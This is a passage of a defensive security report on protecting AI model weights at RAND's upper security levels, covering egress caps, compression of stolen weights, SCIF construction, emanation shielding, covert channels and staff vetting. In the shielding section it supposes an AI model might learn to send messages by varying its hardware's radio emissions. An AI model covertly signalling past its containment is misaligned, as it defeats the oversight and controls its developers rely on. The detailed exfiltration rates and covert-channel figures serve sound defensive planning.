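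Another option is to sign a general-purpose tool once and let researchers change only its settings. This works for standard operations, such as recording activations at a chosen layer. But the more the settings can express, the more they resemble a programming language. At the extreme, a signed notebook would run any code typed into it, which is presumably why the draft bans interactive environments by name. A tool with limited settings is equivalent to RAND's alternative A and is open to the same composition attacks.

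Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences against those. The chips could check that operations run only in an approved order, or developers could merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that the larger ones leak nothing, alone or in combination. Both defences suit work that hardly changes from day to day. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for sites that only run finished models, relies on similarly fixed software, and RAND accepts that this limits how such sites can be used. Interpretability work changes constantly, and it is among the kinds of work for which the SL5 Task Force does not yet know whether these checks are feasible.

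How researchers would work at SL5 matters before anyone needs that level, because the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to it within three to six months of deciding to. A research team that depended on notebooks would have three to six months to rebuild its methods as code that can pass review, unless it had started earlier.

### Bringing auditors to the room

Outside auditors have less access than a developer's own staff. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), writing for the security company Tinfoil, say that developers sometimes give trusted testers, such as the non-profit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, more access than the public gets. But the amount varies, and access to activations and weights is still heavily restricted.

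Volkov and colleagues proposed SCIF-like reading rooms in response to the Mistral and Meta leaks. Mistral had reportedly shared a full model with a few other companies, and an employee at one of them leaked it. Meta was gradually releasing its LLaMA model to researchers and partners when it appeared on the forum 4chan, a week after the announcement. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that neither case involved an audit, but they expected developers to react by limiting outsiders to prompts and answers. The reading rooms were meant to avoid this. Under their proposal, auditors could not bring even paper in or out, which is stricter than RAND's alternative C.

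They call such rooms simple and robust, and say the rooms provide a lot of security for a small investment. That last claim is hard to assess because they leave the analysis of costs to future work. The main drawbacks they name are the expense of building and maintaining the rooms and the inconvenience for auditors. They ask, without answering, whether working in a SCIF would reduce productivity by 20%, a factor of two or a factor of ten. To reduce the expense and inconvenience, they suggest putting rooms in universities and cities where many AI researchers live, sharing SCIFs that universities already have, or setting up temporary ones. Academics could also use the rooms to study models they could not otherwise run, since each room would need powerful computers or a link to them.

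But a room at a university needs either a copy of the weights or a connection to them. A copy gives thieves another target, and RAND recommends keeping weights in a small number of places under central control. With a connection, the room is no longer isolated by itself, and its security depends on the link and whatever is at the other end.

Volkov and colleagues also offer a milder option, a locked-down laptop that only connects to the developer's research system. It would have no USB port, printer or video output, so data could leave only through the screen. They describe this as "human-bandwidth" access, which is accurate if only a person is looking. But an auditor at home could point a phone at the screen. If a program displayed the weights as a changing pattern, at 20 KB per frame and ten frames per second, the phone would record 500 GB in about a month. Monitoring software might well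 notice a screen that flickered for a month, and the developer could lock the laptop remotely, but a guarded room would keep the phone out to begin with.

Auditors may also be unable to enter the most secure rooms. From SL4 upwards, RAND's rules prohibit third parties from having any access to the weights or the protected area around them. Thiergart and colleagues would admit people without the highest clearance if someone who has it escorts them throughout and the developer logs everything they do. An auditor could work under those conditions. The signed-code rule is a bigger obstacle, because an auditor's programs would need approval before they could run on the model. If the developer's staff gave that approval, they would see every test in advance and could refuse to run it.

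## How much data can safely leave?

Researchers have to take some results out of an isolated network for their work to be of much use. An egress budget caps the total amount of data that leaves, and therefore how much a thief can take. Unlike most security measures, it also works against methods of theft the defender hasn't thought of, provided the defender counts everything that goes out.

The guarantee limits only how much data leaves, so it protects only things that are large. A password or a description of a training technique may take up a few kilobytes, which would fit within any limit that allows useful work. RAND similarly notes that a model's architecture is much easier to steal than its weights because it is much smaller.

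A budget also can't rule out theft forever, because a thief can keep what leaves each month and add to it. It imposes a delay:

time to steal a model = size of the smallest useful copy ÷ rate at which data leaves

The developer chooses the rate, but the size is much less certain because it depends on how much damage to the model a thief will accept and how well the thief can repair it.

### The caps at SL3, SL4 and SL5

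RAND proposes a different cap at each of its three upper levels. The table's last column applies these caps to a model with 1 TB of weights.

| Level | Cap | What it covers | Yearly total for a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, alternative B | For example, under 1% of the size of the weights per year | Output from the server where researchers run their own code | 10 GB |
| SL4 | For example, 5% of the size of the weights per year, enforced in hardware | Every continuous connection out of the protected area | 50 GB |
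| SL5 | 50 GB per month | Every route, including storage devices and paper | 600 GB |

For a model of this size, the caps get looser as the levels get stricter. SL5 allows as much data out in one month as SL4 does in a year. This is partly because the SL5 cap covers more routes, and because several people have to approve anything that leaves, which is supposed to happen rarely. But RAND also set the SL5 cap in gigabytes and the other two as percentages, while expecting models to grow. The SL5 cap adds up to 600 GB a year, which is 5% of a 12 TB model but 60% of a 1 TB model. A developer with a 1 TB model who let out the full 50 GB every month would get much less protection than people would expect from SL5.

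The SL4 cap is the hardest to get around over a network. RAND suggests enforcing it with equipment such as limited-bandwidth cables. For a 1 TB model, 5% a year is about 13,000 bits per second, roughly the speed of a phone modem from the early 1990s. An attacker who took over every computer in the protected area still couldn't make the cable faster. A cap that exists only in software is weaker, because the attacker might take over the software too.

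As written, however, the SL4 cap applies separately to each protected area, and a developer may have several, each with its own copy of the weights. A thief who broke into twenty of them could take a different 5% from each and have the whole model within a year. A developer with many copies therefore also needs a cap on the combined output of all its protected areas. RAND says choosing the SL4 threshold more accurately would take further research.

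### Checking the SL3 figures

For SL3, RAND gives the example of a connection limited to 400 KB per hour:

400,000 bytes × 8 ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 890 bits per second

400,000 bytes × 8,760 hours ≈ 3.5 GB per year

That is 0.35% of a 1 TB model, well below 1%. In the same passage, RAND also mentions "about 100 bits per second", a ninth of the calculated rate. This may be an estimate of one person's reading speed, since the sentence is about what researchers can read and the figure is plausible for that. If so, the connection could supply about nine people reading without stopping. If RAND meant the speed of the connection itself, the figure looks like an error, because the connection would carry only 0.4 GB a year.

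The monthly quotas are harder to reconcile with the cap. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive 1 GB of output a month, with a hard limit of, for example, 50 accounts:

50 accounts × 1 GB × 12 months = 600 GB per year

This is sixty times the 10 GB that a 1% cap would allow for a 1 TB model. If those weights use 8 bits each, it is also more than the 500 GB that the whole model would take up at 4 bits. The connection in the example carries only about 290 MB a month, which is too little to deliver one person's quota.

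RAND argues that the quotas would make theft too slow to be useful, even if several researchers used their entire quotas for it. This is convincing if only one researcher is dishonest, because taking 500 GB would require almost 42 years. It is less convincing if an attacker controls all fifty accounts, because the same theft would then take ten months.

To keep fifty accounts below a combined 10 GB a year, the developer would have to cut each one to about 17 MB a month. That is enough for nearly three million words of plain text, far more than anyone would read. Alternatively, it is enough for about 170 charts of 100 KB each, or eight per working day, which some interpretability researchers would find too few.

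### How small can a stolen copy be?

A thief can use a smaller copy of the weights than the one the developer runs. RAND advises developers to calculate their caps as if each weight took 4 bits, even if it really takes 16. It also warns that a thief might get dangerous capabilities from a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model, which has many sections and uses only a few of them for each token. To allow for this and for future discoveries, RAND recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the size in memory.

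RAND's own SL5 cap looks weak by this standard. A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits is 2 TB, so the useful size would be 200 GB, and the cap of 50 GB a month would let that much out in four months.

Brown and colleagues investigated how far a thief could compress a model. Developers need a compressed model that they can run cheaply every day, but a thief can accept heavy damage from compression and repair the model with further training before using it. They compressed two small open models, retrained them, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores about 25%.

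| Model | Text used for retraining | Bits per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | | 1.5 | 48.5 |

At 1.15 bits per parameter, the smaller model took up about a fourteenth of its original space and lost only 1.6 points. The retraining used a billion tokens, compared with seven trillion for the original training. As a check, Brown and colleagues gave the same retraining to a model filled with random numbers, and it scored 25.6, so the ability came from the compressed file, not the retraining.

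The results for the larger model are much less alarming. It lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, but the researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as much text, so the experiment can't show whether it was harder to compress or just needed more retraining. At about 3 bits, their method did no better than an existing one designed for everyday use.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model might survive compression to 0.1 bits per parameter. They extrapolated this from the error in the weights (how far the compressed numbers were from the originals), which stayed low down to 0.1 bits. They did not fully test what the compressed model could do, and even a small average error in the weights can badly degrade the output after passing through dozens of layers. The 0.1-bit figure is therefore a reason to leave a wide margin when limiting outgoing data, but nobody has shown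 that a thief could recover a working model from so little data.

The next table shows how long a thief using the whole budget would take to steal a trillion-parameter model at each level of compression. The two percentage caps are based on the model's 4-bit size, as RAND recommends.

| Bits per parameter | Size | 1% a year (5 GB) | 5% a year (25 GB) | 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 400 years | 80 years | 40 months |
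| 4 | 500 GB | 100 years | 20 years | 10 months |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 29 years | 6 years | 3 months |
| 0.1 (extrapolated) | 12.5 GB | 2.5 years | 6 months | 0.25 months |

The 1.15-bit row is also an extrapolation from a model more than 600 times smaller. Even so, the 1% cap holds for years in every row. The monthly cap of 50 GB holds for less than a year in every row except the first, so it is too high for a model of this size.

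A developer can set a monthly limit by dividing the size of a compressed copy by the delay it wants. To keep a 1.15-bit copy from leaving for five years, it could release 144 ÷ 60 = 2.4 GB a month. For a 0.1-bit copy, the limit would be about 200 MB a month. A delay of a few years may be enough against a rival trying to catch up, but not against someone who wants the model's help to build a weapon.

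Making the weights harder to compress has not helped much so far. When Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, the compressed file grew by only 3–10%. At 50 GB a month, that would add at most nine days to the three months in the table. They also tried rearranging the weights at intervals, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, but found that an attacker could largely undo the rearrangement.

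They were more optimistic about a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. In their test on a single layer, the mark survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. The mark could help investigators trace a stolen model, but it would not slow the theft.

### Slowing a thief down makes detection likelier

A slow theft gives the defender more days on which to notice it. Brown and colleagues put this into a simple model, in which an outsider collects stolen data through ordinary user accounts, hidden in the replies of a server that answers customers. The time needed, in days, is:

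T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the fraction of the output that can carry stolen data. If the defender has the same probability p of noticing the theft on any given day, then:

chance of success = (1 − p)^T

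In their example, Brown and colleagues assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. They allow the thief up to 200,000 accounts and up to a tenth of the output, and set p at 0.1%. At those upper limits, a service that sends each user ten pages of text a day would leak 600 MB a day. Stealing the full model would take 6,000 days, with about a 0.2% chance of success. Stealing a version compressed to 1/32 of that size would take 188 days, with an 83% chance of success. If each user also received one image a day, stealing the compressed model would take under four days.

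Compression to 1/32 leaves half a bit per parameter, and the small Qwen model lost eight points when compressed slightly less than that. A thief who wanted a better copy could compress the weights to only 1.15 bits per parameter. The text-only theft would then take 431 days and succeed 65% of the time.

These percentages depend heavily on the detection rate, which is a guess. For example, a thief who takes 500 GB at 50 GB a month needs about 304 days. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, the thief succeeds 74% of the time, but at 1% the thief succeeds only 5% of the time. A loose cap may therefore be good enough for a developer with excellent monitoring, but a developer that doubts its monitoring needs a cap low enough to work without it.

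The model also understates the thief's risk in sending data quickly. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that p stays the same however much data the thief sends, although a burst of traffic should be easier to spot than a trickle. They also assume that part of an AI model is worth far less than the whole, which may be wrong for the mixture-of-experts models that worried RAND.

### What developers do now

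At least one leading developer, Anthropic, limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold model weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced these "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls. AI Safety Level 3 is Anthropic's own standard and is not the same as SL3. The company called the bandwidth controls experimental, whereas most of its other security measures follow established practice elsewhere.

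Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker deep in its systems would find it very difficult to steal a model before anyone noticed. To limit the traffic, the company had to find out what data was leaving and why, which also made it better at detecting and responding to attacks. It described the controls as a step towards an air-gapped network, in case it ever has to move its weights onto one.

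In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed these controls first among its notable protections for weights. It said they make the theft of a multi-terabyte model "more time-consuming and detectable", which is a weaker claim than prevention. Anthropic gave no rate in either document, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

Both documents exclude attacks by states that target the company specifically and attacks by "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, which would include nearly everyone who worked in an isolated room.

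The draft SL5 Standard does not give a rate either. Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to set the limit according to the model's size and the threat, so that stealing the weights would take an attacker unacceptably long. They list the specific thresholds as an open question. Their approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. If they aren't, the draft requires other controls.

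They also suggest ways to reduce the output. A reasoning model often writes a long chain of working before its answer. An enclave could delete the working and send only the answer. It could also combine many results into a summary before anything leaves.

### Text compresses better than weights

Compressing the legitimate output lets a developer set a lower cap without giving users less. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tested compression on text written by language models. In a large set of chatbot conversations, a small language model tuned to the topic compressed the text to an average of 9% of its original size without losing anything, compared with 77% for gzip, a common compression program. When a model first rewrote its solutions to competition maths problems more briefly, the text shrank to between 3% and 4%.

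The paper states that weights are generally harder to compress than text, but it does not measure this. Results from Brown and colleagues suggest that text has a real but limited advantage. Compressing weights from 16 bits to 1.15 shrinks a model to 7% of its size, close to the 9% for text, but a sensible budget already assumes 4-bit weights, and compressing those to 1.15 bits shrinks them only to 29%. A developer who compressed all its text and lowered its cap to match would therefore still gain, unless 0.1-bit copies turned out to work.

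*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also describes a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the protected area attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. A large model inside answers them, so only ten bits have to leave. On easier maths and science tests, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems it had got wrong but the large model could solve. On harder tests, the range was 7% to 38%.

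The small model achieved most of that improvement without the ten bits. When it answered its own questions, it fixed 19% of its mistakes on a set of school maths problems, compared with 23% when the large model answered. The large model was also shown the correct answer to each problem, which it would not have in real use. The method is therefore not yet a practical way to use a guarded model, though it would allow a very low cap on outgoing data if it improved.

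Text compression would be easier to adopt, but the computer outside has to run the same small model as the one inside and get exactly the same numbers from it. Tiny differences between chips can make the text impossible to recover. The tests used chat logs, code and maths solutions, but researchers who study a model's internals would also want to take out charts and tables.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* warns that its compression methods could also help someone with access to a model steal more proprietary information per bit. This doesn't affect the limit on stolen weights, but it is another reason not to rely on a byte budget to protect knowledge.

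### The dispute over rate limits

The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about limiting output. Some considered it an extremely useful protection that would hardly affect legitimate work. Others said it would not work and would severely harm legitimate work. The report does not give their reasons, but both views are plausible because systems with access to weights do such different jobs.

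The sceptics have a strong case when the system serves the public. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users. At ten pages each, those users would receive 3 TB of text a day. For their 3.6 TB model, an annual cap of 5% of its size would be 180 GB. The service would reach that cap in less than an hour and a half, or in about 14 hours if it compressed the text tenfold. The developer could spread the traffic over thousands of servers, each with its own cap, but then a thief could collect from many of them at once. For a popular product, an output limit mainly makes theft slower and easier to detect.

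Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model from the systems that make images and speech. The server holding the language model's weights then only has to send text, and the much larger media files come from the other systems.

For research, the supporters have the better case. If fifty people shared 50 GB a month, each could take out 1 GB, or ten thousand charts of 100 KB. If they shared 5 GB a year, each would get about 8 MB a month, or four charts per working day. That would be annoying, but people could still read their results on screens inside and take out only the ones they needed.

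Raw data would not fit under any of these caps. For example, the activations from a billion tokens at one layer take up 33 TB, which would take 55 years to export at 50 GB a month. Some finished products are also too big. A sparse autoencoder with a million features, for a model of width 16,384, has two matrices of 16,384 × 1,000,000 numbers. At two bytes per number, these take up about 66 GB, more than the whole network's monthly budget. Researchers could still use the autoencoder inside, but they would need an exception to the cap to share it with colleagues outside.

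### Data that nobody counts

All these calculations assume that the defender counts everything that leaves. Brown and colleagues model an outsider who cannot plug in a USB drive. Anthropic's controls limit network traffic. The hardware limit in the draft SL5 Standard also covers only network traffic, so storage that people carry between enclaves does not count towards it.

RAND's SL5 cap covers storage devices and paper, and is paired with a limit on the capacity of devices approved for taking data out. But guards can only count the devices they know about. Someone with a hidden 2 TB drive could carry out the whole trillion-parameter model at 16 bits in one trip, without compressing it. Moving the same amount of data out at 50 GB a month would take 40 months.

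## How is the room built and guarded, and what can still leak from it?

The draft SL5 Standard takes most of its construction rules from those for SCIFs, the US government's secure intelligence rooms. The Intelligence Community's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive known as ICD 705, makes all US intelligence agencies build SCIFs to the same requirements. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the details, including the spacing of screws.

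Thiergart and colleagues call an area built to these rules a Red Zone. Every computer with a network path to the protected models has to be in one, and so does every terminal where people use the network, even in a remote office. A Black Zone is an area without such a path, and can be in the same building.

### From the street to the keyboard

A researcher entering a Red Zone would usually cross at least one outer layer first, such as a fence with a controlled gate, a building with its own locks and alarms, or a set of alarmed offices around the room. Outer layers give guards a chance to notice an intruder before the intruder reaches the room. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), which applies the SCIF rules to military buildings, recommends putting the most secure area of a large building in the centre, in the basement or on an upper floor, and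 making people pass through increasingly secure areas to reach it.

The entrance to the room is a mantrap, a small space between two sets of interlocking doors. The researcher must prove their identity in at least two ways, and sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind them. Thiergart and colleagues require a mantrap at every entrance and exit. An ordinary SCIF has one main door, ideally with a small lobby that stops people outside from seeing or hearing inside.

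Beyond the mantrap, the room's walls run from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, continuing below any raised floor and above any hanging tiles. The floor and ceiling must be as strong as the walls. The SCIF rules discourage windows, and the draft SL5 Standard bans them unless a safety code requires one. A duct with an opening larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres) needs steel bars or a grille, unless it is too narrow for a person to fit through.

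The walls are less formidable than people might expect. The standard design is three layers of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound-deadening fill inside. Someone with a power saw could get through it. The wall is there to delay an intruder and make the break-in obvious, and the alarm system has to bring the guards. Motion sensors and door switches cover the room whenever it is empty. For SCIFs inside the United States, the time guards have to respond depends on how staff store the secret material:

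- If staff lock everything in approved safes when they leave, guards have 15 minutes.
- If material stays out but an outer layer protects the room, guards also have 15 minutes.
- If material stays out and there is no outer layer, guards have 5 minutes, and the walls need added steel mesh or plywood.

A running server cannot be locked in a safe, so a machine room presumably counts as a place where material is kept outside a safe. Someone could pull a drive from a rack within five minutes, though perhaps not escape with it. Thiergart and colleagues also want the AI chips to detect tampering, and suggest that the chips could erase sensitive data when they detect it.

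The alarm system protects the room only when it is empty, so it doesn't stop a researcher who is allowed in. If the alarm system breaks down, a cleared person has to stay in the room until someone repairs the system, or guards have to watch the outside continuously.

The researcher's computer has no camera or microphone, and its wireless parts are removed or disabled. The draft SL5 Standard also bans video-conferencing equipment from Red Zones. The standard does not list loudspeakers, but it would make sense to remove those too. Software can use a loudspeaker to send data as sound. A loudspeaker can also work as a microphone, which is why the rules for SCIFs on ships require one-way amplifiers on announcement systems.

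### Keeping signals in

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves as it works, and someone nearby with a good receiver can sometimes recover data from them. Data can also leak through sound, light, or small changes in the power a machine draws. All these signals are called emanations, and TEMPEST is the US name for the study of them and the protections against them.

The main protection against radio leaks is to surround the room with metal, such as foil inside the walls. In an ordinary SCIF, a certified specialist decides whether the room needs this shielding. Thiergart and colleagues require it for every Red Zone. They also require separate power conditioning, so that nobody can learn about the computations by measuring the power line outside.

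They also require a shielded enclosure around each rack that processes a protected model. It has to reduce radio signals by 100 decibels (dB) at frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. Decibels are logarithmic, so the reduction in power is:

10^(100 ÷ 10) = 10¹⁰, or ten billion times

In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so 100 dB of shielding weakens it about as much as moving the receiver 10⁵ times farther away. A receiver that could pick up an unshielded rack from a kilometre away would have to come within about a centimetre of the shielded one. These distances are only illustrative, because the square law breaks down so close to the source. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether racks need that much shielding when the room already has its own. A second layer would still help if someone hid a receiver inside the room, or if the AI model learned to send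 messages by varying its hardware's radio emissions, a possibility they raise.

Data cables also need protection where they leave the Red Zone. An ordinary SCIF needs hardened, alarmed conduit only for unencrypted lines. The draft requires it for all traffic from a Weight Enclave, even encrypted traffic.

The protection against sound is weaker. The Department of Defense describes two grades of wall. With the lower grade, people outside can faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. The higher grade, for rooms with speakerphones or other amplified sound, reduces even very loud noises to a faint sound or nothing. The Department says the insulation protects against accidental overhearing and is not meant to stop deliberate interception, which is what a foreign intelligence service would attempt. Thiergart and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they write that these grades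 prevent eavesdropping through the perimeter.

Few commercial data centres are likely to have such protections. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank report, compared widely used security standards with the needs of sites that train leading models. It found that data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations except for classified work.

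### Why racks of AI chips fit the rules badly

The SCIF rules suit rooms where people read, talk and use ordinary computers. The Department of Defense does warn planners that equipment rooms can produce up to five times as much heat for their size as offices, and tells them to leave at least 10 feet by 3 feet of floor for a special air conditioner. But a single rack of recent Nvidia AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, and a big training site can have over a thousand such racks.

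That heat has to leave the room, and every duct or coolant pipe that carries it out makes a hole in the enclosure. The SCIF rules call for keeping such holes to a minimum. Metal pipes can also conduct signals through the wall, so they may need grounding or an insulating section. The shielded racks have the same problem on a smaller scale, because each one has to block radio waves while letting in enough power and coolant for the chips.

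Some of the rules also conflict at a training site. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says electrical utilities should enter a SCIF at a single point, but the Department of Defense says critical systems may need two separate supplies that follow different routes. A developer would probably want two supplies for a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and would then have to protect two entry points.

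Checkpoints, the copies of the model that a training system saves regularly so that it can restart after a fault, are another problem. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that each one is portable and that existing standards do not sufficiently cover them. Staff in a SCIF can count the secret documents and lock them away at night, but a training system may write a new copy of the weights every few hours.

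Thiergart and colleagues expect that SL5 may need a revised version of ICD 705, plus extra rules for AI data centres. They leave open whether Red Zones can share power, cooling and fire suppression. Developers can avoid part of the problem by separating researchers from the machines, because the researchers' office can then be similar to an ordinary SCIF and only the machine hall needs an unusual design. The draft already allows this if an encrypted and physically protected line connects the office to the machine hall. This also means researchers are rarely near a disk with weights on it.

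### Who may go in

Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone fills in a form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the developer checks it against sources that a private company can legally use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators also interview the person and people who know them. The developer repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

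The restrictions on people's lives differ more:

- SenL-1 and SenL-2 involve a standard non-disclosure agreement and consent to monitoring.
- SenL-3 adds a duty to report foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs.
- SenL-4 adds notice of travel plans.
- SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves the company, and intensive monitoring of their work on the most sensitive systems.

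Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and even people at SenL-4 need an escort from SenL-5. Two authorised people must always be present.

This rule may be harder to follow than it looks. Every terminal on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, so everyone who uses the network needs either SenL-5 or an escort, even if they never handle the weights. The draft suggests a smaller group by describing SenL-5 as the level for custodians of the weights. If one escort could watch five people, a team of 100 researchers would need 20 escorts on every shift. A developer would probably put most of its researchers through the highest level of vetting instead.

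RAND also suggests letting no more than 20 people copy the weights, in addition to its caps on access of 50 people on an isolated network and 100 where output is limited. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to cut access. Fourteen of them were senior staff at leading AI companies, whose colleagues would have to work under the limits.

Nevo's example gives a rough idea of what the limits achieve. It assumes that each person has a 98% chance of not leaking the weights. The table adds the chance that a group contains at least two people willing to leak, since the two-person rule is supposed to stop anyone from leaking the weights alone.

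| People with access | Chance of at least one willing to leak | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 6% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |

On these assumptions, adding the two-person rule to a group of 50 reduces the risk more than cutting the group to 20 without the rule. The real benefit should be larger, because two dishonest people would also have to find each other and get onto the same shift. But their decisions may not be independent, since a foreign intelligence service that had recruited one employee could use that person to identify a second.

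The two-person rule also works only if the second person understands what the first is doing, which is much harder when someone runs a script that reads the weights than when someone carries a server out of the room. The draft therefore requires two people, at least one of them at SenL-5, to approve any operation on the weights themselves in advance. Software can enforce this by splitting a secret key between them, so that neither half works alone.

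Thiergart and colleagues call a private company's vetting "inherently limited" and list its adequacy for SL5 as an open question. A company cannot search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant works for a foreign government. Laws in some states, including California, where several leading developers are based, may also restrict how closely it can monitor staff. Nobody has settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. The government could help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

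The draft's rules for certifying buildings have a similar weakness. A government official has to approve each SCIF, and according to the SCIF rules, a manufacturer's claim to have built one to standard may not be accurate. Under the draft, a developer's own security chief or site security manager would certify its Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. It probably gives some, but the person certifying the building may be under pressure to open it on time.

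### How fast could weights leak without a cable or drive?

Malware can make an isolated computer emit signals that carry data. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have measured many such channels. They reported rates of up to 900 bits per hour from fan noise (*Fansmitter*, 2016), up to 480 bits per second from radio waves from a display cable (*AirHopper*, 2014), and up to 4,000 bits per second from a hard drive's activity light (*LED-it-GO*, 2017). Each channel requires malware already on the computer and a receiver close enough, or with a clear enough view, to pick up the signal.

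The table compares these speeds with that of a phone filming a changing pattern on a screen, using the earlier figure of 20 KB per frame and ten frames per second. The last two columns are for a trillion-parameter model compressed to 1.15 or 4 bits per parameter.

| Channel | 256-bit key | Page of text (3 KB) | Weights at 144 GB | Weights at 500 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan noise | 17 minutes | 27 hours | 146,000 years | 507,000 years |
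| Display cable | Half a second | 50 seconds | 76 years | 264 years |
| Drive light | Under 0.1 seconds | 6 seconds | 9 years | 32 years |
| Phone filming a screen | Instant | Instant | 8 days | 29 days |

Sound and radio channels like these are far too slow for stealing a whole model. Even the drive light carries less than a third of the 13,000 bits per second that RAND's SL4 cap would allow out of a protected area holding a 1 TB model.

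Light is a more serious risk than one row of the table suggests, because a machine room has many indicator lights. If malware controlled 100 of them and a camera could read each one separately, sending 500 GB would take about four months. If a copy at 0.1 bits per parameter worked, a single light could send it in less than ten months. A simple defence is to have no windows or cameras in the room, which closes this route. Covering or disconnecting the lights would also help.

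These leaks are slow, except for those through cameras, which someone could hide in a pen or a pair of glasses. A hidden camera has to store or transmit what it records. Shielding should block the transmission, and guards who search for storage devices should also look for cameras.

### Keys, ideas and memory

A slow leak can still be disastrous if the secret is small. Suppose a courier carries a drive with 500 GB of encrypted weights from one enclave to another, as the draft SL5 Standard allows. Someone who steals the drive can't read the weights without the key, but the key is only 32 bytes long, and malware could send it out through fan noise in 17 minutes. An attacker who stole the key used to sign code could get hostile programs accepted inside an enclave.

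Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to hold its keys in a separate secure component that the rest of the computer cannot read. This protects keys better than trying to silence every fan, because malware on the computer then has no key to send. Passwords are harder to protect this way because people have to type them, but a stolen password is much less useful if logging in also requires a physical token.

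Ideas about how to build models can't be secured inside a chip. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that an idea's strategic value has little to do with how easy it is to protect. Experts at their workshop thought an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A thief would still need computing power, data and skilled engineers to use it, but a rival developer or a major government has those.

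They suggest protecting ideas from onlookers and listeners with measures such as privacy filters on screens, soundproof rooms and devices that mask window vibrations. Staff can label, watermark and track documents, print as little as possible, and clear their desks. Guards can check people for documents on the way out, but these checks are much more likely to catch a stack of printouts than a single folded page, and many ideas fit on one page.

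The developer can guard against leaks from memory only by limiting what each person learns and watching for signs that they are passing it on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the most sensitive research into compartments so that no insider gets all of it. At their fourth level of protection, staff also have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and take compulsory holidays, during which a colleague covering their work may notice something odd. At the fifth level, nobody works in more than one of the top compartments, and some staff might live on site.

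These measures would hinder any research group, since researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge. Interpretability research would probably be hindered more than most, because a model contains the results of many teams' work, and someone who studies how the whole model behaves cannot easily stay within one team's compartment.

Experts also disagreed about how much of the physical protection is worth its cost. At the RAND workshop on algorithmic insights, some participants with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity questioned the need for shielding, soundproofing and similar measures, while most of those from the intelligence community called them essential against states. The need depends partly on what the developer is protecting. If it only wants to keep the weights in, and its keys never leave the chips, soundproofing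 adds almost nothing, and shielding is mostly a precaution against a channel that would take decades to carry them out. Thiergart and colleagues let developers choose which SCIF rules to apply according to the threat, but require shielding in every case.

A developer that also wants to protect its ideas has a stronger reason to pay for the whole room. But soundproof walls do little to protect those ideas if researchers discuss their work in a restaurant. The workshop's participants consistently considered spies and careless conversation a higher priority than any technical method of attack.

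## How have storage devices defeated air gaps?

Spies and leakers have taken data from isolated government networks many times, and in most of the well-documented cases they used ordinary means such as a USB drive, a disc or a bag. In some cases the device carried malware without its holder knowing, and in others an employee copied the data deliberately.

### Malware that arrives on a drive

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 malware frameworks then publicly known that could reach air-gapped networks and get data back out. A framework here is a set of programs that work together, often with some on the isolated network and some on a computer outside. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap, and all did some form of spying. The oldest and newest were 15 years apart, and four came to light in the first half of 2020.

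With most of these frameworks, the attacker never goes near the building. The attacker first infects a computer connected to the internet, often through an email. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the drive. When the same person later uses the drive on the isolated network, the malware runs there, collects files and hides them on the drive. Once the drive is back in the first computer, the malware sends the files to the attacker. A few frameworks did not use a connected computer, and ESET believes they relied on a spy or helper on site.

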